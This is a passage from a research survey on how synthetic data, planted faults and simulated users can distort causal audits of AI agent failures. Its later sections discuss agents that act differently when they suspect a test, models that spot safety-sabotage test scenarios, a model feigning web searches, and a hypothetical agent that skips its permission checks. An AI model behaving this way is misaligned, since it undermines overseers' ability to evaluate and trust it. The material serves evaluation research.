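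Xu's remedy is to generate only the background variables with the large model and to fit separate models for the treatment and the outcome. For language-model data in the main simulation, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated effect from 0.0047 to 0.0004 with one estimator and from 0.0108 to 0.0005 with another. When the treatment effect was simple, however, the fully generated data sometimes gave more accurate estimates.

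Another of Xu's experiments is closer to the auditor's situation. It started with 200 records, some from groups that almost always or almost never receive the treatment, and added synthetic counterparts to fill the gaps. When the outcome model was trained only on those 200 records, the added data increased the average error of all four estimators. For one estimator, the mean squared error rose from 0.0082 to 0.0197. Augmentation helped when the outcome model had additional information. An auditor with only 52 real overeager actions has no such information, and a generator can't supply it.

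### Repairing a generator's output

In *CausalWrap*, Asiaee, Liang and Yan (2026) try to correct the records after generation. The user supplies partial causal knowledge, such as arrows that must or cannot exist and relations that can only go one way ("a higher dose never lowers the response"). A small neural network then learns to shift each generated record. Its training keeps the means and covariances close to those of the real data, discourages large shifts, and penalizes violations of the supplied causal knowledge.

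For a forbidden arrow from a to b, the method predicts each variable from its trusted causes and penalizes any dependence between the residuals, the parts that the predictions leave unexplained. For a one-way relation, it copies a record, raises the cause by 0.5 in the copy, passes both versions through the network and penalizes the network if the effect falls. As the paper describes this second test, a network that changed nothing would always pass, even if the generated data had the relation backwards, because the effect would be the same in both versions. The test therefore constrains the network more than the data. If the network does learn to raise the effect along with the cause, the repair itself has added an arrow.

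The table shows how the correction changed the error in estimated treatment effects. CTGAN and TVAE are two widely used neural generators for tables.

| Benchmark | CTGAN | TabDDPM | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated causal models, average | −4.9% | −0.6% | −5.3% |
| IHDP, based on an infant-health study | about −7% | about −57% | worse |
| Ten simulated settings modelled on a competition | about −19% | about −12% | about −63% |

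The 63% is the best result for one generator on one benchmark, with two random seeds. On simulated data that mixed continuous and yes/no columns, as agent logs usually do, the correction increased CTGAN's error by 23%. Asiaee and colleagues conclude that the correction helps most when the generator clearly violates the rules, and they advise using only a few rules that the user is highly confident in.

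They also tested the repair with a wrong graph by replacing some of the trusted arrows with incorrect ones. The effect error stayed stable with up to 30% of the arrows wrong. This is weak evidence that the repair tolerates a wrong graph, because the test used TabDDPM on a linear simulated model, where the correction had reduced the error by only 1.7% with all the arrows right. A repair that changes the answer so little won't do much damage when its arrows are wrong. They also measured only the effect error and did not learn a graph from the repaired records.

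The paper acknowledges that correct but incomplete knowledge can cause problems. Suppose the toy auditor rightly forbids a direct arrow from long context (L) to harm (H), but forgets to list the skipped check (S) as a cause of harm. L and H are associated only through S, but the method can't account for that path, so it treats the association as a violation and tries to remove it. If it succeeds and leaves the other relations intact, L and H become independent without conditioning on S. Given a table of L, S and H, PC would then make S a collider and draw H → S, so that harm appears to cause the skipped check.

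### Learning a graph, then learning it again

An auditor with no trusted graph might learn one from the real runs, generate more runs that obey it, and add them to the dataset, hoping to learn a better graph. *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) describes a way to generate the extra runs. The method fits a regression that predicts each variable from its direct causes in the graph, and stores the residuals. To make a new record, it draws values for the root causes from the data, then works down the graph, predicting each variable and adding a residual picked at random. The new records obey the graph because the method picks each variable's residual independently of the others.

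The researchers compared causal-residual bootstrapping with neural generators on 100 random linear models with ten variables each. They added generated records to the original data and ran the PC algorithm on the combined set. Adding more records from the neural generators made the recovered graphs worse, but adding more bootstrapped records did not. This is good evidence against adding records from a generator that ignores causal structure. It can't show that the bootstrap discovers anything, because the bootstrap takes a graph as input, and any structure recovered from its records may simply be that graph.

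An example shows how strong the circularity is. Suppose two variables have a sample correlation of 0.25 in 52 real runs, with no other path between them. The test statistic is 52 × 0.25² = 3.25, just under the threshold of 3.84, so the learned graph omits the edge. In 1,000 new runs that follow this graph, the variables are independent. Adding these runs to the real ones lowers the correlation to 0.012 and the statistic to 0.16, so if the edge is real, the combined data contain much weaker evidence for it.

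Suppose two other variables are unrelated in the agent but have a sample correlation of 0.28 by chance in the 52 real runs. The statistic is 4.08, which is barely enough for the graph to include an edge. The 1,000 new runs reproduce the fitted relation, so the correlation is about the same in the combined 1,052 runs, and the statistic rises to 82. The edge now looks certain, although there are still only 52 real runs.

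Evidence about an arrow's direction can become circular in the same way. DirectLiNGAM can identify the direction in linear data with non-Gaussian noise. Gajewski and colleagues found that it still worked on their augmented data, whereas an earlier augmentation method preserved the independencies but weakened the evidence about direction. The newer method's advantage depends on the input graph being right, because if an arrow in it is backwards, the new records will contain the same kind of evidence for the wrong direction.

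When the researchers augmented data with a learned graph, prediction error fell from 0.422 to 0.383 with 100 records from a physical test apparatus. It rose from 0.364 to 0.457 on a housing dataset and also rose on two wine datasets. They warn that missing or reversed arrows can limit the benefit. When Tugnoli and colleagues guided TabPFN with a graph that PC had found in the training data, the match to the real correlations improved significantly in none of 35 settings and worsened in seven.

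In *A Guide for Practical Use of ADMG Causal Data Augmentation*, Poinsot and Leite (2023) found that even with the true graph, the earlier method needed at least 300 observations to improve predictions. The method also spread the influence of outliers through the new records. Poinsot and Leite left the effect of a wrong graph to future work.

### Rules in agent datasets

Agent datasets made under explicit rules raise the same questions. No published experiment appears to have learned a causal graph from either of the two datasets discussed here, so the arrows below are inferences about what could happen, and the rates are invented.

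The drift dataset in TRACE sorts agent traces by type of drift. A filter left 318 traces of one type and 400 of each of the others. If that type also started with 400, the filter removed 82, or about a fifth. The unequal totals do little harm by themselves, but it matters which traces were removed. If half the traces of every type had long contexts before filtering, and all 82 rejected traces were long ones, long contexts would make up 37% of the filtered type and 50% of the others. A learned graph would then connect context length to the type of drift. Keeping the rejected traces would make it possible to check whether this had happened.

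A rule-based simulator then adds repairs to the traces as events in the run, not as edits to a finished record. If the rule chooses the repair from the type of drift, a graph will contain an arrow from drift to repair that describes the rule. If each type of drift always gets the same repair, no one could tell from the data which repairs work, because π in Xu's formula is 0 or 1 within each type and the weight on the effect is zero. A generator or predictor could then be completely wrong about the effect of a different repair and still lose no accuracy on the dataset.

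StateForge requires disturbances to be repaired before a run ends, so every disturbance in a table of finished runs comes with a repair. This isn't evidence that the agent reliably recovers. The table also can't be used to tell whether unrepaired disturbances lead to harm, which is probably what a safety auditor most wants to know.

Other arrows would depend on how a dataset enforces such a rule. If a run continues until the repair is complete, disturbances make runs longer, and a graph may show disturbances causing long contexts. If the generator instead discards unrepaired runs, long contexts can become associated with fewer disturbances. Suppose disturbances occur in half of all runs, whatever the context length, and the agent repairs 90% of them in short contexts and 60% in long ones. Among the runs that remain, disturbances appear in 47% of those with short contexts and 38% of those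 with long ones. Long contexts would then seem to prevent disturbances, although they actually make the agent worse at repairing them.

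## Audits of datasets with planted failures

A fault injector can leave traces in a dataset just as a repair rule can. Researchers plant failures mainly because labelling them takes almost no work. Experts had to read every log to label the natural failures in Who&When, whereas the Aegis dataset contains 9,533 failures that were generated and labelled automatically. If someone plants an error at step 12, the label is "step 12". But the injection may also change other things at that step, and those changes will then appear alongside the planted errors throughout the dataset.

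In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) looked for such changes in three benchmarks. Each run in Who&When Pro has one planted error, and the runs come from several agent systems. AFTraj mixes planted and natural failures. Aegis contains multi-agent conversations with planted errors, and the task is to identify which agents were at fault. In all three, a judge, usually a language model, has to find what went wrong. Nobody appears to have learned a causal graph from these datasets and checked it, so what follows about graphs is inference.

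### Four tests

Finding a mistake usually means comparing steps. In one Who&When Pro run, an agent in a text game decides that a book "has been accounted for" and sets off to put it down. That sounds reasonable until one reads the previous step, where the agent was still looking for the book. Xu and Gao use four tests to find out whether a high score really requires this kind of comparison:

- Input restriction: give a simple predictor only part of the log, such as the text of one step, and count how often it finds the labelled step. If it succeeds, that part of the log contains a cue.
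- Cue following: move or reword the cue, leave the error where it is, and see whether the judge's answer changes.
- Residual accuracy: score the judge only on the runs that the cue-based predictor gets wrong.
- Aggregation: recompute the scores with a different mix of failures or a different metric, and see whether the ranking of methods changes.

### Where the reasoning stops

Who&When Pro contains 311 runs, each 30 steps long, of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games about household tasks. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on weighted word counts. It scores each step without seeing the others, then picks the highest-scoring one. On tasks it had not trained on, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, which read each run in full, found it in 58.8%. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models might well do better, but finding every faulty step in these runs does not require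 comparing one step with another.

Nearly all of the signal is in the agent's written reasoning, and without it the classifier's accuracy falls to 21.2%. Some of the wording clearly comes from the injection. In 46 of the 53 runs with a planted loop, the reasoning at the faulty step begins "Repetitive loop". In the other seven, the error is at step 1, where there is nothing to repeat, and the reasoning begins "No prior actions to repeat", which an unaided agent would be very unlikely to write.

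However, deleting such stock phrases lowers the accuracy only to 98.4%, and the classifier gives its largest weights to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". Xu and Gao cannot tell whether this wording comes from the injection process or whether the planted mistakes are easy to see. If they are easy to see, the classifier has found a real property of these errors, but natural errors may not share it.

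The same classifier found 95.2% of the faulty steps in 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents. The injection also seems to have changed the formatting in these runs. The reasoning contains a Markdown block of Python code at 45% of the steps before the faulty ones, but at none of the faulty steps. The classifier doesn't rely on this difference, since its accuracy was still 96.2% after all the code was removed.

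In ALFAgent, the faulty step can also almost always be found without reading the text. Who&When Pro plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then resuming the run. The resumed steps in ALFAgent contain no reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. The remaining run has no reasoning anywhere.

To see whether judges use this cue, Xu and Gao moved it. They had another language model fill the empty reasoning fields with plausible sentences about the task, so that the reasoning continued to step 30 while the error stayed in place. Let f(X) be the step that the judge names in run X, c(X) the step that the cue points to, and X′ the edited run. The follow rate is

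$$\Pr[f(X') = c(X') \mid f(X) = c(X),\; c(X') \neq c(X)].$$

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 together had named the correct step 361 times, and none of those answers moved to step 30. Their accuracy fell by 4.2 and 9.0 points, respectively. So judges that had never been trained on the labels made little use of the cue.

Judges trained on the labels depended on it heavily. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small open models twice each, and all four versions scored between 99.7% and 100% on held-out tasks. After the edit, scores fell by 98 and 99 points for the two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and by 36 and 31 points for the two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. The follow rate alone would not have revealed this, because at most 8.4% of their answers moved to step 30. Most of the wrong answers were other late steps.

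The new sentences themselves can explain only a small part of these losses. When they were added, the one-step classifier, which cannot see where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points, and the larger model lost 4.5 points before it was fine-tuned. In a control with one version of each model, adding a stock sentence to every step before the error left the cue in place and caused no loss. The evidence that these judges learned the cue from training is strong, but it comes from one agent system and two small models.

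### Planted and natural failures in AFTraj

AFTraj shows a method each run one turn at a time and counts the method as correct if its first alarm is at the faulty turn. The test set has 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that uses only the current turn are each correct on 82 of the 163 failures, but both are correct on only 36.

| Method | All | Natural | Injected |
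|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (classifier on a model's internal states) | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Word classifier, current turn only | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and the word classifier are equally accurate on the 163 failures, but they succeed on very different ones. Each gets 46 right that the other gets wrong. GPT-4.1 finds 57% of the errors that the word classifier misses.

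The tie also depends on the mix. If w is the share of injected failures, the word classifier's lead in percentage points is

$$17.6\,w - 34.5\,(1 - w),$$

which is zero at w = 0.66, almost exactly the share in the test set. With equal numbers of injected and natural failures, GPT-4.1 would lead by about 8 points. With 80% injected failures, the classifier would lead by about 7.

The classifier's 45.7-point advantage on injected failures may not mean that they are easier to spot than natural ones, because the source of a failure is confounded with the type of task. All 37 coding failures are injected, as are 49 of the 58 in mathematics, whereas 46 of the 68 agentic failures (from tasks involving tools or an environment) are natural. Perhaps the classifier is just better at code and mathematics. Within the agentic tasks, its advantage on injected failures shrinks to 12.5 points, and the confidence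 interval includes zero.

Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate experiment on 468 agentic failures. One classifier read a turn's words, while another saw only the turn's role, position, length and two formatting markers. They trained and tested both classifiers on injected failures and, separately, on natural ones. On injected failures, the classifier that read the words scored 64.2%, against 44.6% for the other. On natural failures, it scored 58.1%, against 63.1%. So even within one type of task, the wording of planted errors helps reveal them. It is unclear how much of the original 45.7-point gap this accounts for.

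### From cues to arrows

Suppose an auditor builds a step-level table from the ALFAgent runs, with columns for whether the planted error has already happened (F), whether the step's reasoning is empty (N), and whether the agent makes a further mistake (M). Because the injector produced both the error and the empty reasoning, the table will strongly support an arrow F → N, meaning that errors stop the agent from reasoning. The order of the steps doesn't protect against this mistake, since the reasoning does stop after the error.

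F and N are also identical in almost every run, so each makes the other redundant. The PC algorithm could then delete the edges from both to M, as it did in the toy audit when a consistency rule overwrote an error flag. The graph would include an effect of errors that doesn't exist in the agent and omit another that may exist.

The missing code blocks in smolagents could lead to a similar mistake. A graph with a variable for whether the reasoning contains code would link that variable to the error, and a developer might then make the agent write code in its reasoning at every step. The data provide no evidence that this would prevent a natural error.

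In Who&When Pro's runs of MathChat, a system for solving math problems, 79% of the planted errors are at the final step. An error there has no later steps to affect, so these runs contain almost no information about how a failure spreads.

A planted fault can mislead even if it leaves no cue. In the toy audit, long contexts make the agent skip its permission check, and 54% of the runs with a natural skip have a long context. If the auditor has too few natural skips, they might instead plant skips in randomly chosen runs where the agent made its check. Then 27% of the runs with a planted skip have a long context, as do 27% of the runs left unchanged. Context length and skipped checks are therefore independent in the resulting data, and the arrow L → S disappears. The arrow from tool errors disappears in the same way. Because the auditor's random choice determines which runs contain the fault,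 the log no longer records the circumstances that lead the agent to commit it. Planting a fault is an intervention, do(S = 1), which can reveal the effects of a skipped check but not its causes.

Recording the source of each run in its own column works for simple mixtures, but it is less useful for AFTraj. The AFTraj test set has no natural coding failures, so the column cannot separate a feature of coding failures from a feature of planted failures.

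How a graph is built probably affects how much the point where the reasoning stops distorts it. A language model without special training might not rely on that point when drawing arrows, since the untrained judges mostly ignored it. But statistical tests respond to any dependence in the table, and a model trained on the labels will learn whatever predicts them.

### Aegis and overall resemblance

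*AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built from runs in which a team of agents solved its task, with the model's randomness set to zero. Another language model then tampered with an agent's input or replaced its output, aiming to introduce one or more of 14 kinds of error. The error types came from a taxonomy that other researchers had built from more than 150 natural failures. The dataset includes only the altered runs that failed. Since the same tasks had succeeded without the tampering, there is good reason to think that the planted errors, taken together, caused the failures.

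A run has 2.6 planted errors on average, and the labels list all of them as causes, although some may have made no difference. In MacNet, one of the six agent systems, the tampering affected 3.6 of the four agents on average. This probably helps explain why Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 had almost the same F1 score (50.0%) as a predictor that blames every agent in every conversation (49.2%). However, GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents far more often (20.7% against 1.5%). A causal graph built from these labels without checking them would probably have too many arrows into the failure.

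Kong and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that the failures they planted resemble real ones. Three experts classified the errors in 100 runs without seeing the labels. Their chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the labels was 0.81. This is good evidence that the planted errors are of the intended kinds.

The researchers also used a language model to map the 600 runs in Aegis's test set and two collections of natural failures to points in space, so that runs with similar meanings lie close together. The centre of the Aegis runs was 0.521 from one natural collection and 0.398 from the other, while the natural collections were 0.490 apart. By these distances, Aegis differs from the natural collections about as much as they differ from each other. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they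 are well separated, was 0.11 for synthetic against real runs.

A comparison of whole runs can easily miss a cue in one step. If, as a simplification, the point for a 30-step run is the average of the points for its steps, an injection that moves the faulty step by a distance of 1 moves the whole run by only about 0.03, far less than distances of 0.4 or 0.5. A classifier that looked at each step separately could still find the faulty one every time. Distances between datasets don't measure how a planted error differs from neighbouring steps in the same run, which is the difference that reveals it.

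The researchers also removed file paths, timestamps and other formatting before the comparison. That is sensible for comparing meaning, but an auditor would usually learn a graph from logs that still contain these details. Xu and Gao's simple predictors for Aegis used only the speakers' names, so it is still unknown whether its faulty messages have recognizable wording. Training a classifier on the individual messages would test this more directly than the silhouette score does.

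Training results suggest that Aegis contains both general information about failures and patterns specific to the dataset. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on it raised the F1 score for naming faulty agents from 35.8% to 76.5% on Aegis's own test set, but only from 49.9% to 51.1% on Who&When. With longer training, performance kept improving on Aegis but began to fall on Who&When, which Kong and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the style of the synthetic data. Reinforcement learning on the same data transferred better, raising the 14B model to 54.4% on Who&When and the weaker Qwen3-8B from 27.8% to 50.9%.

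### Conditions for a defensible injection

In building a benchmark for agent auditors, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CATCHBENCH*, set five conditions that planted failures must meet before they count as evidence:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. No baseline that exploits only how the data were constructed can detect it trivially.
3. Runs with and without the fault have comparable distributions.
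4. The labels do not depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that the fault is real.

They applied the conditions to two of their own datasets, and neither passed. The first dataset records which earlier step each step depends on. They planted each fault by changing or deleting one of those links. For example, a step that reads a file may then depend on an outdated version. The links in unedited runs follow a fixed rule that the edit breaks, so a program that checks the rule finds every planted fault, which violates the second condition.

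The second dataset changes a value inside the run and then recomputes all the links, which removes the telltale break. For one kind of fault, the team found only 16 places to plant it, in 6 of 660 runs. For the other kind, none of their checks found a shortcut, but they had not shown that the checks would have caught one. They therefore left the first three conditions undecided, and human confirmation is still missing. Zhao and colleagues give neither dataset any weight as evidence, which seems right because finding no shortcut means little when the checks have never been shown to detect one.

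A third case involves agent configurations that grant more permissions than a task needs. In one of six sources, the configuration always listed the necessary permission first. A rule based only on order found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms.

The ALFAgent runs in Who&When Pro clearly fail the second condition. There is some evidence that Aegis meets the first, third and fifth conditions, but much less that it meets the second. The five conditions are meant for testing detectors, however, and a dataset could meet all of them and still be unsuitable for learning a graph. In the toy audit, for example, each planted skip could be a realistic skipped check, but planting them at random removes the arrow from long contexts to skipped checks. To preserve that arrow, the auditor would have to plant skips more often in long runs, at the agent's natural rate, which would require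 already knowing much of what the graph was meant to reveal.

### Realistic errors in the wrong places

Some researchers let a language model write the failed run and its label together. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to locate faulty steps. To create the training data, the researchers gave a language model a real failed run and asked for a different line of reasoning with a different root cause. Repeating this produced 1,564 training runs for one half of Who&When and 2,604 for the other. Each label is only the model's judgment about a run it made up, because no agent carried out these runs and nobody could correct the supposed root cause to see whether the task then succeeded.

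The generated runs contain some useful information. StepFinder found the labelled step in 29.6% of Who&When's algorithm-assembled runs and 23.0% of the others, compared with 15.1% and 4.6% for random guessing. This accuracy is the main evidence, though indirect, that the generated runs resemble natural failures. A causal graph learned from the generated runs would describe a language model's account of how failures develop.

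Making planted errors more realistic may not solve these problems. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into correct solutions to arithmetic problems and small Sudoku puzzles. They followed each error with an admission of the mistake and the right step, then trained three small language models to produce the admission and the correction. They designed the errors after studying those that models make on their own. For multiplication, between 95% and 99% of the models' natural errors exactly matched one of 10,000 synthetic errors.

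The models learned to recognize the synthetic errors but often missed natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma-3 recognized 83% of the synthetic errors but only 20% of the natural ones, even though the synthetic errors covered 99% of its natural errors. Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the synthetic errors but only 8% of the natural ones on Sudoku, where the researchers did not measure coverage. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the synthetic ones. Final accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication and by about 10 points for two of the three models on Sudoku.

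Wu and colleagues think the reason is that natural errors depend on context. A model makes them at steps where it is prone to slip, whereas the injector chose its steps at random. A simpler explanation, that a model repeats its arithmetic mistakes when it checks them, may account for part of the result in multiplication. It fits Sudoku less well, because recognition collapsed there too, even though a move is much easier to check than to find.

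These were arithmetic exercises and puzzles, so the result applies to agent logs only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because the injector produced the right errors but separated them from the situations where they occur, as random planting did in the toy audit. The researchers also asked language models to write more natural errors, but the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, much as in the planted loops in ALFAgent.

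### Planted faults and real incidents

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) provides the most direct comparison between planted faults and real incidents. It plants faults in data pipelines, for example by renaming a column or duplicating a key, and asks agents to trace the wrong result back to its source. It also includes real incidents from public code repositories, keeping those where the old code reproduced the problem and the published fix removed it. The table shows how often each model found the cause. The first three models were tested on 10 real incidents and the last three on 40.

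| Model | Planted faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 43% | 70% |
| gpt-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 69% | 97% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 41% | 5% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 20% | 0% |

The models ranked in the same order on planted and real faults in both comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ranking of three models would match one time in six. Accuracy on planted faults did not match accuracy on real ones. DeepSeek's model found 41% of the planted causes but only two of the 40 real ones.

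In the first comparison, the planted and real faults had no category in common. Almost all the real incidents were errors in query logic, and they typically produced a wrong number without an error message.

Error messages can reveal the cause of a fault. Kwok and colleagues checked whether an agent had looked at at least half of the relevant evidence before giving its answer. Across seven models on planted faults, 23% of the correct diagnoses failed this check when the fault produced a visible error, and none failed when the fault was silent. A causal graph of how agents reach a diagnosis could therefore contain a shortcut from the error message to the answer that is absent in most of the real incidents. A graph of why pipelines fail would have arrows from renamed columns and duplicate keys, but no node for the faulty logic that caused the real failures.

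## Comparisons of simulated runs with real ones

DataTrace compared planted faults with real ones, but a simulator may also supply the user, the tools and the task. A difference in any of these can change what the agent does. The direct way to check for such changes is to measure the same thing in simulated and real runs. Researchers mostly compare how often the agent fails, sometimes what kinds of failure occur, and only occasionally what causes them.

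Matching failure rates are only weak evidence that a simulator has the right causal structure. Suppose a simulator exactly reproduces two of the toy agent's rates, with long contexts in 30% of runs and skipped checks in 12%. If the simulated agent skips the check in 12% of runs whatever the context length, the simulator is still missing the arrow from long context (L) to skipped check (S).

### People and simulated users

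In many agent benchmarks, a language model plays the customer the agent has to help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this practice on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. They had 451 crowd workers and 31 language models play the customer for the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

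Besides failure rates, the researchers measured how the customers behaved. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained polite wording, compared with 15%. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and rarely showed real frustration. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with actual people. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the role-playing instructions, so a simulator could match the human success rate just by being too cooperative in some conversations and too confused in others.

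The human customers' judgments also often differed from the results of τ-bench's automatic check, which tests whether the database ends in the right state. Customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They may be wrong, since they can't see the database. But if an auditor uses the check to fill in the "failure" column, the graph will show what leads to a wrong database state, which may not be what leads to poor service.

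Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared types of failure as well as rates. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through retail tasks from the same benchmark with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and decided who was at fault in each. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people, while the user was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2% respectively. The samples are small, but chance would not usually produce a gap of 24 points.

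These are shares of failed runs, so the agent's share could be lower with people simply because people cause more failures themselves. If the agent caused 10 failures per 100 runs with either kind of customer, while simulated customers caused another 10 and people another 30, its share would be 50% with simulated customers and 25% with people. But overall failure rates in the study were fairly similar, at about 50% in the simulated runs used to choose the tasks and 55% with American participants, so agent errors probably did cause fewer failures with people. Perhaps a confused customer often makes the conversation fail before the agent reaches the step where it would have gone wrong. Either way, a graph of the simulated failures would overstate the role of the agent's own errors and understate that of misunderstandings.

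Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated users underestimate the agent's success on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with American participants and in none of the simulated ones. But they classed these tasks as hardest because the agent failed all five simulated attempts at each. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent would probably have succeeded in some new simulated runs.

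The agent's success rate also varied among human users. Among Americans, it succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant. An auditor who replaces simulated users with one convenient group of people may still miss causes that matter for another group.

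### A cause that never varies

If simulated customers always cooperate, an auditor can miss a cause that affects real runs. Suppose real customers lose patience in 40% of runs, and the agent skips its permission check in 25% of those runs but only 5% of the others. In 100 real runs, the dependence test statistic would be about 8.5, above the threshold of 3.84. If customers lost patience in only 1% of runs, with the same effect on the agent, the auditor would need about 480 runs to expect a statistic above the threshold. If simulated customers never lose patience, no number of runs is enough. The column recording lost patience contains a single value, so it can't be associated with anything, and PC leaves it unconnected. The auditor may not even think of creating that column, because no customer in the logs loses patience.

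A simulator with only patient customers can also hide causes that do vary. Suppose long contexts make the agent skip the check only when an impatient customer is pressing it to hurry. Context length then has no effect in the simulated runs, so the arrow from L to S disappears too, even though many of those runs have long contexts.

When simulated users are always cooperative, their patience doesn't vary, so it can't be a hidden common cause within the simulated runs. The learned causal graph will therefore mainly miss true arrows rather than include false ones. Pooling simulated runs with real ones can add false arrows, because patience then differs between the two sources.

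The obvious remedy is to make simulated users more varied, but this is hard to do realistically. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had more success by telling simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulation had represented worst. However, an auditor looking for causes doesn't need the average simulated user to resemble the average person. If a coin flip decides which simulated customers lose patience, the auditor can detect the effect of impatience even if it is unrealistically common or rare. The simulated impatience still has to resemble the real kind closely enough to affect the agent in the same way.

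### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method uses messages from real users instead of invented ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the replies and compared those rates with the rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

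Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was, on average, at least as accurate as the simulation. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. It was closer to the actual rate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

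The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, the researchers also gave GPT-5.4 conversations from its own deployment, so that only the technical environment differed from production. This environment accounted for most of the gap in the categories with the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

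A simulation can therefore be unrealistic even when it uses real users' messages. Something in the production environment made calculator hacking much more common, and a causal graph learned from the simulated replies would have no arrow from that feature if the simulation lacked it or never varied it. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the production software.

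Most of the study concerns single replies, which contain little information about failures that develop over many steps. For coding agents, the team used about 120,000 logs from OpenAI's own staff and had a language model imitate the tools. This model had access to the original log, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids. The researchers compared only realism and rates, and did not check whether the same causes led to misbehaviour in real and simulated runs.

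### When the agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particularly troublesome difference between simulation and deployment because it can change how the agent responds to everything else. Suppose the toy agent skips its check in 20% of runs it believes are real and 5% of runs it suspects are tests. Long simulated runs give it more chances to notice something fake, so suppose it becomes suspicious in 60% of long runs and 10% of short ones. It then skips the check in 11% of long simulated runs and 18.5% of short ones.

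An auditor who doesn't record whether the agent suspects a test will find that long contexts make it skip fewer checks. Varying the context length in the simulator will give the same result, because the effect is real there. But long contexts reduce skipping by making the agent suspicious, so the effect nearly disappears in deployment, where the agent rarely suspects a test. Suspicion can also be a hidden common cause of two behaviours. If it makes the agent both run its checks and avoid harm, skipped checks and harm will be associated even if neither affects the other.

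Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether a log came from a test, and they searched the model's reasoning for explicit remarks about being tested and for reasoning about how its overseers would judge it. The copy classified at least 98.9% of logs from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of production logs. For simulated deployments, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of production. That is a large improvement on conventional tests, though it comes mostly from ordinary chat. Because the comparison covers only awareness rates, it shows that one possible distortion is smaller, but not that the causal structure is the same.

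A model may suspect that a run is simulated because of the task or because of the environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers summarized tasks from logs of the UK AI Security Institute's own staff using the coding agent Claude Code, then ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. If a model can tell these runs from the originals, it must be detecting a difference in the environment.

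Most models did worse than chance on this comparison, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated environment contained scenarios designed to tempt a model into sabotaging safety research, the models could tell these scenarios from real use. In their reasoning, they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion is less of a problem because a similar task in deployment would arouse it too. The argument is reasonable, but they had no real logs of such tasks to check it against. Auditors studying rare, dangerous situations will usually lack such logs too.

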